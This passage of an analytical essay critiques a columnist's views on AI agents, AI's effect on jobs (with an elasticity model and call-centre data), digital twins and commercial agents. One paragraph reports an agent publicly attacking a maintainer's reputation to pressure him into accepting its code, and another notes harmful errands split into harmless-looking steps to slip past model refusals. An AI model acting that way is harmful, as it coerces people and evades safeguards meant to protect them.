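Elgan also warns that AI has "zero concept of ethics, morality or legality". That may be true if he means that a language model has no conscience, but we can't predict from that how an agent will behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to refuse various harmful requests. An agent running on one of these models may well decline a plain order to fetch stolen goods, unlike software with no ethical training. For the question of harm, that difference in behavior matters more than whether the model has a concept of ethics.

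The training has limits, though. A model can only react to the text it receives, and each of the stalker's errands looks harmless on its own. OpenClaw also lets users switch to another model, including one on their own computer whose training may be much weaker. And the ClawHub malware didn't depend on a model once a user had pasted the script into Terminal. Elgan's sentence is wrong about the best-known models, but their training removes only some of the risks he lists.

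### Proxies that run amok

A few paragraphs before this warning, Elgan dismisses Moltbook's agents as proxies for the people who type the prompts. In the warning, he describes AI "running wild" and hiring people "to do its bidding". Both can be true, because the first claim is about who was behind the posts on one site in one week, and the second is about what the software could do. An agent acting as a person's proxy can still do harm, as Dana's did when it bought a stolen camera.

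The two claims have different implications for blame. If people dictate what agents do, it is easy to say who is to blame, and the agent is no more mysterious than a telephone. The question becomes hard only when an agent chooses steps that its owner didn't foresee. Elgan's warning depends on agents making such choices, but his only sustained argument in the column about how agents behave supports the view that people dictate what they do.

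He also applies his skepticism unevenly. He took RentAHuman's description of itself at face value when he should have asked who was really posting there. Even in his own account of a hire, a person starts the process, because the agent is trying to follow "a user's instructions".

An incident six days after the column shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about an OpenClaw agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer's reputation to pressure him into accepting its code. The maintainer asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if necessary, but it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying attention. Willison thought it looked like something such an agent might do on its own, but added that an owner could easily have prompted it. The maintainer suffered the same attack either way. He had no way to find the owner, and having one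 would have helped him whether or not the owner had ordered the attack.

### The Carelessness Industrial Complex

Elgan blames a culture more than any one builder. He calls it the Carelessness Industrial Complex, after "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's phrase for the alliance of armed forces and arms makers. He takes "carelessness" from *Careless People*, a 2025 book by Sarah Wynn-Williams that, in his summary, reveals what enormous power combined with indifference did at Meta. He extends the idea from one company to an industry because carelessness is "incentivized and rewarded with billions of dollars and massive power". He also sees it in politics and the media, and thinks OpenClaw's rapid rise is probably its purest form.

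The comparison with Meta is loose. Meta is one of the richest companies, whereas Steinberger had a weekend project that had been famous for about two weeks. Elgan also infers indifference mostly from the speed of the releases. A post by Schlicht, quoted in Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab*, is better evidence: "I threw this out here like a grenade and here we are."

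The claim about rewards is easier to check, and later events mostly supported it. On February 15, nine days after the column, Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. In Fortune's *What OpenAI’s OpenClaw hire says about the future of AI agents*, Goldman (2026) presented the move as a bet on OpenClaw. RentAHuman won a place in Y Combinator's spring 2026 program. According to Liteplo's biography there, he "broke the internet" and reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks.

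OpenAI hired Steinberger despite a widely publicized malware problem, while Koi was still finding hundreds of new malicious skills in the directory he had released. OpenAI presumably wanted him because he had built an agent that many people liked, so the hire doesn't show that anyone rewards carelessness.

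## AI at work: jobs, digital twins and commercial agents

In February 2026, Elgan worried about software that hires people and tells them what to do. He was much calmer about the more common worry, that companies will stop hiring people, in his March 11 blog post, *AI is like a machine gun for your mind*. The post is about AI in general, not agents, and its title plays on Steve Jobs's 1990 description of the computer as a bicycle for our minds.

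Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked gun in 1862, during the American Civil War. As Elgan tells it, Gatling reasoned that one gun could fire as many bullets as a hundred soldiers, so future wars would need far fewer soldiers. Armies instead grew, by Elgan's count, from 3.7 million soldiers in the Civil War to 65 million in the First World War and 127 million in the Second.

Elgan thinks that people who expect AI to shrink companies are repeating Gatling's mistake. He predicts that AI will eventually lead companies to expect more output from each worker, and that some will use the gain to produce more while others use it to save on wages. He expects the first group to easily outcompete the second, so companies will need more employees than before, and more skilled ones.

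### How much more would customers buy?

Whether Elgan is right depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices, which he leaves out. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a factor *a*, and companies pass on the whole saving, so the price falls to 1/*a* of its old level. Let *e* measure how strongly demand responds to price, so sales grow by a factor of *a*^*e*. Each worker now produces *a* times as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of *a*^*e* / *a*, or *a*^(*e*−1).

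Suppose productivity doubles in an industry of 100 bookkeepers and the price of bookkeeping halves. If *e* is 0.5, customers buy about 41% more bookkeeping, and the industry needs only 71 bookkeepers. If *e* is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and the industry needs 141. If *e* is exactly 1, they buy twice as much, and all 100 bookkeepers keep their jobs.

Elgan's prediction of more staff requires an *e* above 1, and he gives no reason to expect one. Even in his own example, the winning company doubles its output "with the same employees" and adds no staff.

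His argument from competition doesn't show what happens to total employment. A single firm that halves its price can take customers from its rivals, so it may well hire. But firms can't all gain customers at each other's expense. If one bookkeeping firm doubles its output without adding staff and bankrupts a competitor of the same size, the competitor's employees lose their jobs and no new ones are created. Competition explains why a company might be afraid not to change, but the total number of jobs still depends on how much bookkeeping people want.

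The calculation also depends on the optimistic assumption that customers get the whole saving. If productivity doubles but prices fall by only a quarter, there is work for only 77 of the 100 bookkeepers, even with an *e* of 1.5.

Armies work differently because a general needs more firepower than the enemy has, so when both sides get machine guns, both may want more soldiers too. Governments can conscript those soldiers and pay them out of taxes, whereas a company has to find a buyer for every extra tax return. Elgan's prediction is most plausible for office work that resembles an arms race, such as lawsuits, advertising and computer security. His figures only weakly support anything broader, since they compare one country's civil war with two world wars, and he admits that many other factors were involved. The comparison also stops in 1945, and most rich countries now have much smaller armies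 than they did then, with much deadlier weapons.

A machine gun also needs an operator. Six days before Elgan's post, Fortune (2026) published the opposite view from Daniel Miessler, who runs a company called Unsupervised Learning. He argued that companies have never wanted to pay people and would rather have machines do everything, as they already prefer in factories. If AI can do a job without an operator, more demand for the product creates no more of that work for people, however large *e* is. Agents would matter most here because they are meant to take over the steps that a chatbot leaves to its user. Elgan ends his post by saying that AI won't lead to "fewer operators", but this assumes that AI will still need them, which is the point he and Miessler disagree about.

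### "One shred of evidence"

Elgan calls it "AI-washing" when companies blame their layoffs on AI. He says he hasn't seen "one shred of evidence" that AI is the reason, and attributes the layoffs to inflation, tariffs, market uncertainty and other factors, though he offers no evidence for those causes.

Shortly before Elgan's post, Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company, Block, would cut 4,000 jobs, about half its staff, and told investors that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more. Futurism reports that critics doubted such claims and saw AI as an excuse. A chief executive's word is weak evidence here, because investors would rather hear that the company's AI tools are good than that it hired too many people.

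The investor Marc Andreessen later agreed with Elgan that AI was not the real reason for layoffs. *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he called AI a "silver bullet excuse" and said companies were 75% overstaffed, whereas Elgan blamed tariffs and inflation. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would presumably prefer that nobody blamed them for unemployment.

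Commonwealth Bank in Australia is a better case than Block because outsiders could observe what happened there. The bank rolled out AI agents and planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) recounts in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* that the rollout led to a surge in calls and the bank reversed the cuts. So at least one company seems to have genuinely intended to replace people with AI, and then found it still needed them.

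### Call centers

Answering customers' questions is close to what a chatbot does, so call centers should be among the first places where AI affects employment. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company, which sells workforce data, has 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009. Only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and most of those quarters had already passed when Elgan wrote his post.

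The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Elgan asked for only a shred of evidence, and this is circumstantial evidence that AI caused the decline, but it isn't proof. Companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and customers may have moved to apps and websites that don't use AI. Comparing call centers that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't would be a stronger test than looking at a worldwide total.

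Suppose, for illustration, that AI had made call center workers 15% more productive and was the only cause of the 5.3% fall in employment. The formula would then give an *e* of about 0.6, well below what Elgan's argument requires.

The American figures suggest why he might not have noticed. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites government statistics showing that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. Its article, written by consultants, suggests that the true decline is probably closer to 10%. It also estimates that 30% to 45% of call center workers leave every year, so employers have to fill more than 750,000 vacancies annually. Employers could have eliminated all 106,000 jobs without layoffs by leaving a small share of those vacancies open, in which case a journalist looking for layoffs would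 have found none.

The Philippines seems to show the opposite. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece by J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, describes an outsourcing industry that employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Punongbayan writes that recent employment figures show it is still expanding. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes further in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026), arguing that AI is fueling the expansion of the call center industry, which people expected it to shrink. This is the case where *e* is above 1. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in 1865, observing that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more of it.

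But a simpler explanation for the Philippine growth may be that American companies moved jobs there. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* mentions that large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home over the same period. Moving a job from Ohio to Manila raises Philippine employment without raising the world total. The same article says that Philippine employment in the industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain the earlier part of that growth. The industry also includes back-office and IT work, which may grow while call centers shrink.

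The worldwide count is the better guide to whether AI leaves more or less of this work to do, and it has been falling. Punongbayan is mainly concerned about entry-level jobs, which fits one part of Elgan's prediction. If companies do want employees "with even greater skill", beginners will find it harder to get in. As Revelio Labs points out, call centers in middle- and lower-income countries long gave people a dependable way into formal office work, and that way is now narrowing.

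### Digital twins and the people they stand in for

Companies can also use AI to replace people they don't employ, such as customers who answer surveys. In *Digital twin tech is a double-edged sword* (December 5, 2025), Elgan announced a Computerworld column on this subject. He thinks simulating real people can be powerful, but that people tend to object when a digital twin represents the views of leaders, celebrities, customers or the public. They want to deal with the real leader, and to be asked for their own opinions rather than simulated. He warns companies that this can damage their reputations, though he says attitudes may change.

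The column draws on a survey of 1,303 American adults by First Insight, a company that sells customer feedback to retailers. First Insight's *Digital Twin Tech Is A Double-edged Sword* describes the survey. Of the respondents, 48% had never heard of a digital twin. After an explanation, 69% said they would trust a brand less if it relied on twins instead of asking customers. Given the choice, 55% wanted brands to ask them directly and 8% preferred simulation.

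Elgan is more careful than First Insight about another 58% figure, the share of people who would become "detractors". In a subheading of its press release, *Nearly 70% of Shoppers Would Lose Trust*, the company states that all 58% would actively warn others. Further down, it includes in the same group people who would only be less likely to recommend the brand. Elgan writes that they "might warn others".

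He should have been more careful about the rest. Many respondents learned what a twin was from a company that sells an alternative to twins, and the question was about a brand that used twins instead of real feedback, so it isn't surprising that people preferred real feedback. They might have minded less if a brand had used twins to narrow forty package designs down to three and then asked customers about those. He concludes that "the public doesn’t trust the idea of being represented by a digital twin", but the respondents were talking about shops, so their answers don't show how people feel about twins of leaders or celebrities.

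IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* reports that Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, used a digital twin of himself for part of an earnings call in 2026, and mentions rumors that Meta was working on one of Mark Zuckerberg. Elgan's argument combines two objections, one about the consent of the person copied and one about the people who expect to hear from that person. Sidhu obviously consented to his own twin, so only the second objection could apply, on behalf of the investors who had expected to hear from him.

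Elgan's other claim, that simulation can be powerful, is easier to test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions to create a digital twin, then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy score measures how close the two answers are. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

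| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The digital twins' 75% accuracy is less impressive given that random answers reach 63%. Asking each person nearly two and a half hours of questions added almost no accuracy beyond what age, sex, politics and a few similar facts provided. The correlation did improve, but only to about that between height and intelligence.

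Businesses may care more about the average customer than about any particular one. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking roughly ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. An earlier study of over 1,000 people had more encouraging results with twins based on two-hour interviews, but its data aren't public.

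In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that twins can reproduce the average effect in an experiment while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove every link between a person and their twin. Newer models and richer personal data improved some of the measures, but they didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher had to ask. A brand that replaced its surveys with twins might annoy its customers and also get poor information. These findings support Elgan's advice to be careful better than his own evidence does.

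It also matters for the agents that Peng and colleagues mention as a possibility, which would negotiate, work or even date on someone's behalf. Such an agent has to guess what its owner wants whenever its instructions don't cover a situation. If it relied on a twin of this quality, it would often guess what people of the owner's age and politics want.

### Agents for sale

Elgan's blog touches on commercial AI products mainly in the notes to podcast episodes. The October 2025 notes list ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, among the topics without evaluating it. In December, he joined a discussion of how retailers turn inflated prices and AI shopping tools into headlines about record sales. The January 2026 notes are more pointed, citing Google's new AI features for Gmail as the latest example of companies "pushing everyone to use AI for communication". These remarks are mostly about the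 sellers and don't address how well the products work.

Olson wrote in November 2026 that Salesforce was struggling to interest businesses in Agentforce, an agent service then almost two years old. She also cites a review by the research firm Gartner, which found that fewer than 10% of companies' agent deployments were producing a "robust" return on investment. This fits Elgan's remark in March that he saw no general evidence of AI raising productivity, although an agent can save workers time and still cost more than that time is worth.

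Consumers have been slower still. Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and agents arranged only 500 of the deliveries and four of the rides, fewer than two in a million. A year earlier, First Insight had announced that 68% of holiday shoppers who used AI planned to buy directly through it. Holiday gifts and taxi rides are different purchases, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of surveys of people's intentions, including the one in which 58% of shoppers said they would turn against a brand for using digital twins.

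Meta's agent, Muse, has done much better, reaching 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks. This shows that many people will try an agent offered by a company they already use, but not how many errands they will trust it with. Olson estimates that the use of agents would have to grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the industry's spending on data centers.
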